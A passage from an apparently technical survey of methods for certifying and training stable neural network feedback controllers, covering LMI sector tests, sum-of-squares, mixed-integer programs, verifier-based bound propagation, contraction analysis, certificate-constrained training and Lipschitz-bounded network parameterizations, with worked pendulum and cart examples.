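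In one of their examples, again with two states and five neurons, the solver returned h₁ = (−0.628, −0.778) and λ = 0.104. Only one neuron is active along this line, and the state doubles about every 6.7 units of time. Anyone can check the result without trusting the solver by substituting the numbers into the equation.

In another example, the dual solution did not have rank one. Nishinaka and colleagues then added conditions that the vectors h, λh, λ²h and so on would satisfy along a growing line, which gave a sequence of problems. The second problem was inconclusive, but the third produced a rank-one solution with λ = 0.486. The matrix in the third problem has 21 rows, compared with 165 for the standard hierarchy of polynomial relaxations at the same order. There is no proof that the sequence always finds a growing line when one exists.

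The method also misses some kinds of instability. A loop whose trajectories all spiral outward has no straight-line trajectory, so no problem in the sequence has a rank-one solution. For such a loop, a diverging simulation is more informative.

In *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems*, Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2024) apply duality to the whole class of slope-restricted functions. A rank-one solution to the dual problem yields an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 that gives the loop a second equilibrium. When such a solution exists, no test that uses only the slope restriction can certify global stability, however many multipliers it uses.

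When the analysis finds an activation function that destabilizes the loop, the loop may still be stable with the actual one. In an example with four neurons, the destabilizing function is zero for inputs between 0 and 0.42 and reaches only 0.011 at 0.80, where tanh is 0.66. An engineer who gets this result should switch to inequalities that exclude such a function, such as local sectors or ReLU products.

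### A test presented as non-conservative

The program of an April 2026 conference on control and machine learning in Prague lists a talk by Gramlich and Pauli (2026), *Non-conservative Stability Analysis of Linear Systems in Feedback with ReLU Neural Networks*. Its keywords are ReLU networks, global asymptotic stability, quadratic constraints and LMIs. The program entry contains no theorem, run time or slides, so it is unclear exactly what the talk claims and how much computation the method needs. "Non-conservative" could mean that a single LMI test correctly determines whether any given loop is stable, or that a sequence of increasingly large LMIs eventually certifies every stable loop.

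Some conservatism is to be expected, because deciding stability is NP-hard in general and no polynomial-time test can be exact for every loop unless P = NP. Perfect quadratic constraints alone would not make a test exact. The stable loop that sends x to −2x or 0.25x, depending on the sign of x, has no quadratic Lyapunov function in its state, so an exact test must also allow a richer Lyapunov function or some form of memory.

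### Sum-of-squares programs

A polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares, as in x⁴ − 2x²y + 2y² = (x² − y)² + y². An SDP can search for such a form, which allows Lyapunov functions of higher degree. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) apply this to neural controllers in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*.

The sum-of-squares method treats continuous-time polynomial plants exactly. It also describes ReLU exactly with polynomial constraints, but it still needs sector and slope bounds for tanh. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the engineer fixes the polynomial degrees in advance and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

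Their first example is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

z̈ = −z − ż − z³ + u.

The controller has two layers of two ReLU neurons. A Lyapunov function of degree four proved global stability. An analysis that instead used the linearized model with a sector bound on z³ verified stability only within a radius of 0.2. The plant is globally stable without control, so this is an easy case for the method that keeps z³ exact.

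A discrete-time version of the problem became too large to solve because substituting a cubic update into a Lyapunov function V of degree 4 gives a polynomial of degree 12, whereas the time derivative of V has degree 6.

The next plant has three states and is unstable without control. Its neural network controller has five layers of five tanh neurons. Even a quadratic V certified a region close to the true one, which Newton and Papachristodoulou found by exhaustive search.

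Sum-of-squares methods can also exclude plants that cannot occur. For a pendulum of unknown length l, Newton and Papachristodoulou make δ = 1/l a variable in the polynomials, so all the coefficients that depend on the length change together. They found a quadratic Lyapunov function V for all lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 meters, but only for angles within ±0.1 radians and angular velocities within ±0.3 radians per second.

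More recently, Detailleur and colleagues introduced two activation functions that polynomial constraints describe exactly. They suggest approximating trained tanh networks with these functions, which would require accounting for the approximation error.

### Mixed-integer programs

A ReLU neuron is linear once one knows whether it is on or off. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, represent this choice with a variable β that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input v between −1 and 2, the constraints are

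w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w ≤ v + (1 − β),  w ≤ 2β.

The constraints give w = v when β = 1 and w = 0 when β = 0, so the description is exact. If β could take any value between 0 and 1, an input of 0 would allow outputs up to 2/3. The solver starts from this relaxation and uses branch and bound to tighten it, fixing more and more of the variables. Neurons whose inputs never change sign don't need such a variable.

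Schwan and colleagues study neural networks that imitate model predictive controllers for linear plants. One of their tests computes the largest difference between the network's output and the predictive controller's. If the predictive controller tolerates input disturbances of that size, the state reaches a small set around the equilibrium, where a linear controller takes over. Their other tests use the predictive controller's optimal cost as the Lyapunov function V and check that it decreases from every state in a given set.

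The second approach represents the network, the plant and V exactly, but it doesn't search for a different V. If V increases from some state, the loop may still be stable. Even when V decreases everywhere in the set, one must find a level set of V inside it, as with the ellipsoids. Schwan and colleagues report that their tests verify more controllers than an earlier mixed-integer method based on the approximation error and the Lipschitz constant, but take longer.

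### Learned Lyapunov functions and bound propagation

The Lyapunov function V can be a neural network, trained until it appears to decrease along trajectories. A verifier then has to prove the decrease. It divides the states into boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on the change in V over each one. If a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box, or considers the on and off cases of a ReLU neuron separately, and computes new bounds. The bounds come from relaxations that become more accurate with every split.

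Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that earlier methods required the Lyapunov function V to decrease throughout a region chosen in advance. This is stricter than necessary because the certificate covers only a level set of V, and when the region is a box, its corners usually lie outside that set. They use the verifier α,β-CROWN and also cover controllers that do not receive the full state.

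The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a corresponding condition:

if c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, then dV/dt < 0.

The verifier proves that V decreases at every state where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. The lower limit is necessary because V does not change at the equilibrium, so no box containing the equilibrium can pass a test for strict decrease. The check therefore proves convergence only to the small set where V < c₁. Proving convergence from there to the equilibrium requires another argument, such as an LMI for the linearized loop with a certified region that contains this set.

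If V is a ReLU network, one can instead list all the regions on which it is linear. *Hyperlyve* (2026) does this in parallel and proves that checking the interiors is enough, even though V has kinks at the boundaries. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) addresses the related problem of constructing a ReLU Lyapunov function for a loop that is itself piecewise linear.

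### Contraction and interval analysis

A loop is contracting if any two trajectories approach each other exponentially, with distances measured by a metric M(x) that may vary over the state space. Contraction is stronger than convergence to one equilibrium and also allows a controller to track moving targets. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train the controller and the metric together and certify the result.

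The condition concerns the eigenvalues of a matrix that depends on the state. Bound propagation gives an interval for each entry, and the test must cover every matrix within these intervals. With ten states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners to check, but a known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 without making the test more conservative. All the conservatism in this step comes from the intervals, which don't capture relations between the entries.

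How one writes the formula matters as well. In a scalar example from the paper, the expression to bound is

2θ(r + θ(J + 0.5)),

where θ lies in [0.5, 1], r in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1]. Bounding it in this form gives [−5, 0], which is the exact range and proves contraction. Multiplying out the brackets first gives [−5.75, 1.5], because interval arithmetic then treats repeated variables as independent. Harapanahalli and colleagues choose a factored version of the matrix condition for this reason.

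Their main example is a ten-state quadrotor. The controller and the metric each use a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 seconds, including compilation, and produced a certified region covering positions within ±10 meters and roll and pitch angles within ±22.5 degrees. They split only the roll and pitch ranges, into 100 pieces in total.

Trajectories may leave this region, and some simulated ones did before returning, so it is not a region of attraction. The certificate also ignores limits on the control input. A guarantee requires a tube around the target trajectory that fits inside the region. The simplest version uses a ball of radius R and covers starting states within R/√50 of the target. For hovering at the center, the angle limits restrict R to at most 0.39, so this guarantee covers only starting states within about 0.056 of hovering, in combined units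 of meters, meters per second and radians. A tube shaped by the metric could be larger but is hard to compute.

### How the costs grow

Each method has a different bottleneck. The table shows how the main one depends on the number of states and neurons:

| Method | What limits it | 4 states, 64 neurons | 10 states, 64 neurons | 4 states, 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI with sector bounds | Unknowns in P and the multipliers | 74 | 119 | 522 |
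| Sum of squares, degree 4 | Rows of the matrix in the SDP | 2,415 | 2,850 | 133,903 |
| Mixed-integer program | On-off patterns, at worst | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁵¹² |
| Listing linear regions, one hidden layer | Regions, at most | 679,121 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| Bound propagation | Boxes, with ten intervals per state | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| Contraction | Corner checks per piece | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |

Mixed-integer solvers and verifiers usually rule out most branches early, so the actual work can be far below these numbers. The counts for bound propagation and contraction also leave out the extra splitting that larger networks tend to need because their bounds are looser. The mixed-integer tests of Schwan and colleagues need additional on-off variables for the predictive controller's constraints.

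The main count stays small in all three columns only for the sector test and contraction. The sector test's small count comes with the losses described above, and its solution time still grows quickly with the size of the network. For contraction, the count covers only one piece of the region and doubles with each additional state.

### Certified regions for the pendulum

Several papers use an inverted pendulum of 0.15 kg and half a meter, but they rarely certify the same loop. Areas are in radians times radians per second:

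| Test | Network | Plant in the certificate | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (2020) | Two layers of 32 tanh | Bounds on the sine, torque limit 0.7 Nm | Ellipse, no area given |
| Zhang and Xu (2025) | Same as Yin and colleagues | Linearized, friction 0.05, length 0.49–0.51 m | 1.56 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Same as Yin and colleagues | Linear, from noise-free measurements | 1.76 |
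| Pauli and colleagues (2021) | Two layers of five tanh | Linearized | Plotted ellipses |
| Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) | Taken from Pauli and colleagues | Bounds on the sine, torque limit 1 Nm | Larger than those ellipses, plotted |

The larger region (1.76) comes from noise-free measurements, which determine a single plant, while the smaller one (1.56) is valid for a range of lengths. The difference therefore doesn't show that measurements give a better test than a model.

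The last two rows come closer to a fair comparison. Newton and Papachristodoulou used a V of degree four and certified a visibly larger region than Pauli and colleagues did with Zames–Falb multipliers. Newton and Papachristodoulou's bounds on the sine also allow the linearized gravity term, so the improvement does not come from an easier gravity model. But they assume that the controller acts continuously, whereas Pauli and colleagues work in discrete time. They also describe the network as having five layers of five neurons instead of two.

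Newton and Papachristodoulou also tried the test of Yin and colleagues on this problem and found no solution. That test had succeeded on a network with more neurons but fewer layers than the one Newton and Papachristodoulou describe, so its failure here is weak evidence of how it performs in general.

The size of a certified region shows how conservative a test is only when compared with the true region of attraction. For a pendulum with two states, simulating from a fine grid of starting states would give a good estimate of the true region. Running every test on the same network and plant would then show how much of that region each test fails to certify.

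## Training a controller under a certificate constraint

All the tests so far apply to a network that is already trained. If they fail, an engineer can look for a tighter test or train a different network that passes.

Training for reward alone doesn't lead toward such a network, because the reward depends only on the controller's behavior, while the certificate also depends on how the weights produce it. For example, writing u = −0.8 tanh(x) with two neurons instead of one shrank the certified interval by almost three quarters without changing the reward.

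A controller may earn a high reward without stabilizing the system. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) penalized only the squared torque on a pendulum. Each run ended once the pendulum had fallen far enough, with no penalty for the remaining time. The unconstrained networks learned to output zero torque, so the pendulum fell.

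### Why the joint search is not convex

With fixed weights, the stability test is an LMI in P and the multipliers. During training the weights are unknown as well, and the inequality contains products of P and the weights. Even linear controllers have this problem. Take the two-state plant x⁺ = u with u = Kx. Both

K₁ = [0.5, 4 ; 0, 0.5] and K₂ = [0.5, 0 ; 4, 0.5]

stabilize it, since all their eigenvalues are 0.5. Their average, [0.5, 2 ; 2, 0.5], has an eigenvalue of 2.5, so the state grows. The set of stabilizing controllers is therefore not convex.

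A change of variables solves the problem for linear controllers that receive the full state. With Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ, the condition that V decreases becomes

[ Q, (AQ + BL)ᵀ ; AQ + BL, Q ] ≻ 0,

which is linear in Q and L. The controller is then K = LQ⁻¹. For K₁ and K₂ one can use Q₁ = diag(32, 1) and Q₂ = diag(1, 32). Averaging the Qs and the Ls instead of the Ks gives K = [0.5, 0.12 ; 0.12, 0.5], which is stable.

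*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, which Yin, Seiler and Arcak wrote with Jin, extends this to neural networks. It applies loop shifting to each neuron, so that a neuron in the sector [α, β] has the output

w = ½(α + β)v + ½(β − α)z, with |z| ≤ |v|.

The linear equations of the loop then take the form (x⁺, v) = M(x, z), where M contains the plant and the rescaled weights. With one multiplier per neuron, the stability condition is

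Mᵀ [P, 0 ; 0, Λ] M − [P, 0 ; 0, Λ] ≺ 0.

This has the same form as the Lyapunov inequality for a linear loop, with the neurons' signals treated as extra states. The same substitution therefore works, where Q has diagonal blocks P⁻¹ and Λ⁻¹, and L is the rescaled weights times Q.

Training still requires the constraint f(N)Q = L, where N contains the actual weights and f rescales them, and this constraint is not convex. Without it, the solver could choose L freely, and the rescaled weights LQ⁻¹ generally wouldn't correspond to a layered network, in which many entries must be zero. The constraint is also needed because the sector limits depend on the weights.

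### Imitation learning with a splitting method

Yin and his coauthors deal with this constraint through the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps one version of the controller that imitates an expert and another that satisfies the LMIs, and gradually brings the two together. The inputs are a linear plant model, a box of permitted states, and recorded states with the expert's commands. Each iteration has three steps:

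1. Gradient descent changes the weights N to reduce the imitation error and the mismatch f(N)Q − L.
2. An SDP finds Q and L that satisfy the LMIs, favoring a large ellipsoid and a small mismatch.
3. If the mismatch is below a tolerance, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the mismatch to a running correction that penalizes it more strongly in the next iteration.

Training produces a network and a certified ellipsoid. It is not guaranteed to converge, because the imitation error and the mismatch are nonconvex in the weights.

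The 2020 experiments used three linear plant models and networks with two layers of tanh neurons. For a pendulum with 10 neurons per layer, the algorithm stopped after 16 iterations with a mismatch of 0.17 between the actual rescaled weights and those that satisfied the LMIs. The certificate strictly applies only when the mismatch is zero, so one should solve the SDP again with the final weights fixed. The permitted angles also extended to 2.5 radians, where the linear model overstates the torque of gravity by a factor of four.

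A network with 16 neurons per layer, trained to control a scale-model aircraft, had a larger certified ellipse than the linear expert it imitated. Giving the ellipse more weight enlarged it further but made the imitation less accurate. In the car experiment, raising the weight on the ellipsoid from 100 to 500 also increased its volume, by about 10 percent (the determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 543 to 663), but moved the simulated steering further from the expert's. Both car networks, with 10 neurons per layer, ran about 30 times faster than the predictive controller they imitated.

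*Imitation Learning of Stabilizing Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) compared ADMM with projected gradient descent on a related problem. ADMM generally did better, and for linear controllers it needed only a few iterations. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies ADMM, with the same two-part objective, to small local power grids.

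### Reinforcement learning with a projection

When there is no expert to imitate, training can alternate steps that increase the reward with semidefinite programs (SDPs). *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) does this for plants whose controller receives only some of the states. The controller is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. Its output is a weighted sum of the measurements, the hidden state and the outputs of one layer of neurons.

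If the test uses the global sector [0, 1], the linear part of this controller must stabilize the plant by itself, and the neurons add a nonlinear correction.

Gu and colleagues keep the rescaled weights as unknowns, so the reward gradient and the SDP act on the same numbers. One can write the stability condition without any products of weights and P, but it then contains both Q and Q⁻¹. To remove the inverse, they use a matrix version of the inequality

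1/q ≥ 2p − p²q,

which holds for every q > 0 because the difference between the two sides is (1 − pq)²/q. The right side is the tangent to the curve 1/q at q = 1/p. Replacing Q⁻¹ with this tangent gives an LMI in Q and the weights together. It is stricter than the original condition, but the two agree at the point of tangency, which is the P from the previous iteration. They treat the multipliers in the same way.

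The algorithm starts with a P from a conventional linear design. In each iteration, it takes a gradient step to increase the reward, solves an SDP for the nearest weights that satisfy the LMI, and updates P and the multipliers. The previous certified controller always satisfies the new LMI, so the SDP has a solution. Every controller the SDP returns has a certificate, which also bounds how fast the state decays.

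Their six simulated tasks in 2021 included two pendulums, a car and the New England power grid. The constrained controllers converged in all of them. Ordinary policy gradient, which had no constraint, produced controllers that diverged from some starting states in every task except the car, which is stable without control. Ordinary policy gradient also settled at a lower reward in three tasks. Part of the constrained method's advantage comes from its projection, which uses a model of the plant that ordinary policy gradient doesn't have.

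### Implicit networks and when they have one output

Junnarkar and colleagues use a larger class of controllers, in which any neuron may feed any other. In the notation of the sector test, the neurons' outputs solve

w = φ(Hw + c),

where c collects the contributions of the measurements and the controller's memory. Since w appears on both sides, these are implicit networks.

The equation may have no solution or several. For one ReLU neuron, w = ReLU(2w + 1) has none, because the right side always exceeds w, while w = ReLU(2w − 1) has the two solutions 0 and 1. A controller needs exactly one solution for every c, which control theorists call well-posedness.

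*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, by Calafiore and El Ghaoui, shows that for activation functions such as tanh and ReLU, there is exactly one solution if the largest eigenvalue of |H| is below one, where |H| contains the absolute values of the entries of H. Repeated substitution then converges to this solution from any starting guess. In a layered network, this eigenvalue is zero whatever the weights. The earlier condition on the row sums of |H| is stricter but easier to enforce during training, because one can project each row separately.

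Another condition takes the signs of the weights into account. For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, the solution is unique if some positive diagonal Λ satisfies

ΛH + HᵀΛ − 2Λ ≺ 0.

For a single neuron, this inequality reduces to H < 1, so H = −5 satisfies it but not the eigenvalue condition. However, repeated substitution can fail when H = −5. For example, with w = ReLU(−5w + 1), the iterates alternate between 0 and 1 and never reach the solution, w = 1/6. The stability test of Junnarkar and colleagues already contains this inequality in non-strict form, so making it strict also ensures well-posedness.

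### Dissipativity as the constraint

Junnarkar and colleagues require the closed loop to be dissipative, which means that a storage function S satisfies

S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫ s(d, e) dt for every T ≥ 0,

where d is the disturbance, e the output of interest, and the integral runs from 0 to T. The supply rate s determines what the constraint demands. With s = 0 and a positive definite S, the constraint is stability, and with s = γ²|d|² − |e|² it limits the gain from d to e to γ. The plant may also contain an uncertain block that satisfies an IQC.

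With S(x) = xᵀPx, the condition again multiplies unknowns together. Products with Λ are easy to remove, because one can treat ΛH as a single unknown and divide by Λ afterwards. Products with P need a substitution that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali published in 1997 for linear controllers. This substitution uses as unknowns the plant's blocks of P and P⁻¹, and combinations of these blocks and the controller matrices. After solving the resulting LMI, one recovers the controller by factoring a matrix and solving a set of linear equations.

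For a fixed supply rate and a fixed multiplier for the plant's uncertain block, the LMI has a solution exactly when some controller with as many states as the plant satisfies the original condition with positive definite P and Λ.

Training starts from any controller, though a certified linear one is a good choice. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights to increase the reward.
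2. An SDP with these weights fixed looks for P and Λ. If it finds them, the weights stay as they are.
3. Otherwise, further SDPs find the nearest point that satisfies the LMI in the transformed variables and extract P and Λ from it.
4. A last SDP finds the weights closest to those from the first step that this P and Λ certify.

The last step is there because a small change in the transformed variables can produce a large change in the weights. Junnarkar and colleagues found that training directly in the transformed variables gave less consistent results and more sudden drops in reward.

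Tests in 2024 used controllers with 16 tanh neurons and two hidden states. In the pendulum test, where the unconstrained networks let the pendulum fall, the certified neural controller used a tenth of the squared torque of a linear controller with the same guarantee but took longer to bring the pendulum upright. The proof replaces the sine with a sector bound that holds for angles within ±180 degrees, so it covers only level sets of S inside that range. The proof also assumes that the motor can deliver any torque.

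The other plant was a cart carrying a flexible rod. The certificate modeled the rod as rigid and added an uncertain block large enough to cover the flexible rod. It kept the gain from a motor disturbance to the cart's position and velocity at or below about 1. The certified neural controller earned far more reward than the linear one and nearly as much as an unconstrained network of the same type.

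### Disk margins

Engineers often state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins, as do US airworthiness rules for transport airplanes. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how far the timing can shift before that happens, measured as an angle. For example, a delay of 0.07 seconds shifts a signal at 5 radians per second by 20 degrees.

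The gain margin assumes that the phase stays at its nominal value, and the phase margin assumes that the gain does. A loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when its gain and phase change slightly together.

The disk margin covers simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, it multiplies the plant's input by a complex number

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α,

whose magnitude is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. The possible values of f form a disk around 1. Real values of δ change only the gain, which can then vary between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). Imaginary values change only the phase, by up to 2 arctan(α/2). For α = 0.353, the loop tolerates gains from 0.70 to 1.43 (about 3 decibels either way) and phase shifts of up to 20 degrees. It also tolerates a gain of 1.25 together with a shift of 15 degrees, but not both extremes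 at once.

A nonlinear controller has no frequency response, so Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, replace δ with an unknown block of gain less than α, which may be nonlinear and vary over time. If ũ is the controller's output, the plant receives

u = ũ + w, where w = Δ(ũ + w/2).

The gain bound on Δ is an IQC, so the check-and-project algorithm works as before. The designer chooses α in advance. The projection holds the multiplier for Δ fixed, but the multiplier can change whenever the check succeeds without a projection.

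The cart's controller had to meet a margin of α = 0.353, again with 16 tanh neurons and a rigid model in the certificate. The certified neural controller earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same margin earned about 1,500, and the unconstrained networks earned about 3,000.

### Train, certify, retrain

Calafiore and El Ghaoui solve the SDP after training. Their method takes a linear plant model, a cost to minimize in simulation, and a limit below one on the absolute row sums of H. Gradient descent updates the weights, and a projection after each update brings the row sums back within the limit, so the network stays well-posed throughout training. They then fix the weights and solve the LMI for P and Λ.

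If the LMI has no solution, training resumes with a penalty on how much the inequality is violated. One can also change the architecture or start again from a certified linear controller. The procedure accepts a controller only after it passes the LMI or a separate check over a region, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how training went. But the procedure isn't guaranteed to find an acceptable controller, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui call it a heuristic.

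An example with hand-picked weights illustrates the certification step for the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u. The controller has two neurons that feed each other through leaky ReLU functions with slope 0.5 for negative inputs. These functions lie in the sector [0.5, 1], which excludes zero output, so a global certificate is possible. The certificate bounds the discounted cost from a starting state x₀ by 1.30x₀², while the exact cost is 1.07x₀².

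### A neural controller that beats every linear one

Calafiore and El Ghaoui also prove that a neural controller can outperform all linear controllers of finite order when the input has a hard limit. The plant is

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with |u| ≤ 1,

and the starting state is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of βᵏx(k)², with a discount factor β of at most 1.

A linear controller may have any finite number of internal states, but these start at fixed values. Its first input is therefore d + κx(0) for some constants d and κ. To respect the limit for every starting state, it needs |d| + |κ| ≤ 1. The expected value of x(1)² is then

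(1.5 + κ)²/3 + d²,

which is at least 1/12, with the minimum at κ = −1 and d = 0. Since the expected value of x(0)² is 1/3 and later terms cannot be negative, the total cost is at least 1/3 + β/12. Memory can't help, because it affects only later inputs.

The neural controller has two ReLU neurons:

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1).

This equals −1.5x, cut off at ±1. If |x(0)| is at most 2/3, the state reaches zero in one step. Otherwise |x(1)| = 1.5|x(0)| − 1, which is at most 0.5, and the next step brings the state to zero. The cost is 1/3 + β/36, at least β/18 lower than any linear controller's. For β = 1, the reduction is at least 13 percent.

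The advantage comes from saturation, not from learning. The theorem requires that the linear controller never command more than the actuator can deliver. Saturating the linear controller u = −1.5x at the actuator's limits gives exactly the neural controller. The paper acknowledges that no such theorem is possible against arbitrary nonlinear controllers. Its global LMI can't certify this neural controller, because the LMI relies on the sector [0, 1] and the plant is unstable. The direct calculation above proves stability instead.

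### Adversarial training with a verifier

LMI-based training is also as conservative as the LMIs it uses. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak use an LMI design only as a starting point. They keep quadratic constraints for the unknown part of the plant, but the verifier α,β-CROWN handles the sine term, the torque limit and the network directly.

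Their storage function is a quadratic multiplied by a positive factor from a second neural network:

V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))), with 0 < a < 1.

The certificate requires two conditions to hold at every state with V(x) ≤ ρ, for all permitted disturbances and model errors. The next state must also satisfy V ≤ ρ, and V must not rise by more than the supply rate allows. Each training round samples random points and uses gradient descent to search for points that violate a condition. It then adjusts the controller, V and the multipliers to reduce the violations. The training objective also includes a term that favors a larger region. After several rounds in which the search finds no violations, simulations determine how far to extend the region. Once training ends, the verifier searches for the largest ρ for which it can prove both conditions.

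The 2026 experiments used a pendulum with a torque limit of 0.75 Nm and a controller with eight ReLU neurons and two internal states. One experiment certified a gain bound for disturbances of up to a tenth of the torque limit, and the other certified stability when the delivered torque may be wrong by up to 25 percent. Areas are in radians times radians per second:

| Certificate | Area, gain bound | Total time | Area, torque error | Total time |
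|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI, initial controller | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Verifier, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Verifier, after training V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Verifier, after training V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. For the gain bound, which was loose, at 100, the verifier enlarged the certified area by a factor of 51 before any training, and training then added another 52 percent. The areas include every plant state that lies in the certified set for at least one starting value of the controller's memory. As in other work with this verifier, the proof excludes a small ball around the equilibrium.

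### What the constraint costs

On the cart, the neural controller with a guaranteed disk margin got 50 percent more reward than a linear controller with the same guarantee. Its reward was a quarter lower than that of unconstrained networks, but this comparison is less fair because those networks may not be usable. In the dissipativity experiments, which had the same cart and reward, unconstrained networks did not stabilize the cart. The reward doesn't penalize this failure enough, because it strongly favors small forces and each run lasts only two seconds.

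Adding neurons doesn't necessarily improve performance. In the pendulum experiments of Junnarkar and colleagues, the average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, and training became unstable with 32. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences are weak evidence, and the average for the standard setting varied between 0.02 and 0.05 across comparisons.

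The computing time depends mainly on how often a method solves an SDP and how quickly that SDP grows with the number of neurons n:

| Method | SDPs during training | Growth of the work per SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with ADMM | One per iteration, up to 20 in the experiments | n⁶ |
| Projection with a tangent | One per gradient step | n⁶ |
| Check, then project | One check per step, and several projections if it fails | n⁴ for the check, n⁶ for a projection |
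| Train, certify, retrain | One after each round of training | n⁴ |
| Adversarial training | None after the initial design | Verifier instead of an SDP |

Going from 16 to 64 neurons multiplies the work for a projection by about 4,000 and for a check by about 250.

Projecting less often saves time but can reduce performance. On the pendulum, the average cost was 0.02 with the check at every step, 0.05 at every fifth step and 0.23 at every twentieth. Jin and Lavaei's rescaling of the weights avoids the SDP during training but enforces only a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

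A penalty on the largest positive eigenvalue of the violated inequality can replace the projection. In the dissipativity experiments with the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as projection. On the cart, a penalty strong enough to produce certified controllers left them close to their starting point, with about a quarter of the reward that projection achieved. Recurrent equilibrium networks need neither a projection nor a penalty, because every choice of their free parameters satisfies the stability inequality.

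## Networks that satisfy a stability condition by construction

A direct parameterization computes the weights from a set of free parameters, using a formula whose result always satisfies the matrix inequality. Ordinary gradient methods can then train the free parameters without a projection, a penalty or an SDP, and the guarantee holds throughout training.

The formulas use the fact that, for any matrix X, the matrix H = XᵀX satisfies H ≽ 0, because aᵀHa = ‖Xa‖² ≥ 0 for every vector a. Every symmetric matrix H ≽ 0 can also be written this way. One can therefore train X without constraints and read the weights off the entries of H. However, the inequality for a layered network requires zeros in certain positions, and XᵀX generally has none there.

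### One layer with a prescribed Lipschitz bound

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, solved this problem for layered networks. Their building block takes an input x and returns

h = √2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries ψᵢ, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The Lipschitz constant of this layer is at most 1.

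To see why, let two inputs differ by a. The neurons' inputs then differ by v = √2 Ψ⁻¹Ba and their outputs by some vector p with pᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiplying each of these inequalities by ψᵢ² and adding them up gives ‖g‖² ≤ √2 gᵀBa, where g = Ψp. The layer's outputs differ by √2 Aᵀg, and since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

‖√2 Aᵀg‖² = 2‖g‖² − 2‖Bᵀg‖² ≤ 2√2 gᵀBa − 2‖Bᵀg‖² = ‖a‖² − ‖a − √2 Bᵀg‖² ≤ ‖a‖².

The numbers ψᵢ² are LipSDP's multipliers, so training now adjusts the multipliers and the weights together.

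It remains to generate A and B from free parameters. With one neuron and one input, they are numbers with A² + B² = 1, and

A = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²),  B = −2y/(1 + y²)

satisfy this for every y. For y = −0.5, A is 0.6, B is 0.8, and the product of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is 2AB = 0.96. No value of y can push this product above 1. For larger layers, a matrix version of the formula, the Cayley transform, uses two free matrices in place of y.

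Stacking such layers and scaling the result by L gives a deep network with Lipschitz bound L. The outgoing matrix of one layer and the incoming matrix of the next merge into a single weight matrix, whose norm may be larger than 1. Wang and Manchester prove that this construction yields exactly the networks for which LipSDP, with one multiplier per neuron, certifies the bound L.

The construction is therefore as conservative as LipSDP. For example, the two-neuron network that approximates a cosine has a true Lipschitz constant of about 0.93, but LipSDP can certify only a bound of 1, so training with a limit of 0.95 cannot produce that network.

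In a 2023 experiment, Wang and Manchester fitted a square wave using networks with eight hidden layers and a Lipschitz limit of 10. The steepest slope a search found was 94 percent of the limit, compared with 65 percent for networks built from orthogonal weight matrices. With a limit of 1, the product of the layers' norms was about 66, so that product is a poor estimate of such a network's Lipschitz constant.

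They also tested image classifiers on inputs altered to cause mistakes. On a dataset with 100 classes, their largest network classified 48.5 percent of slightly altered images correctly, compared with 42.5 percent for an orthogonal network of the same size. A controller's measurements can be altered in the same way, but they did not test a controller.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

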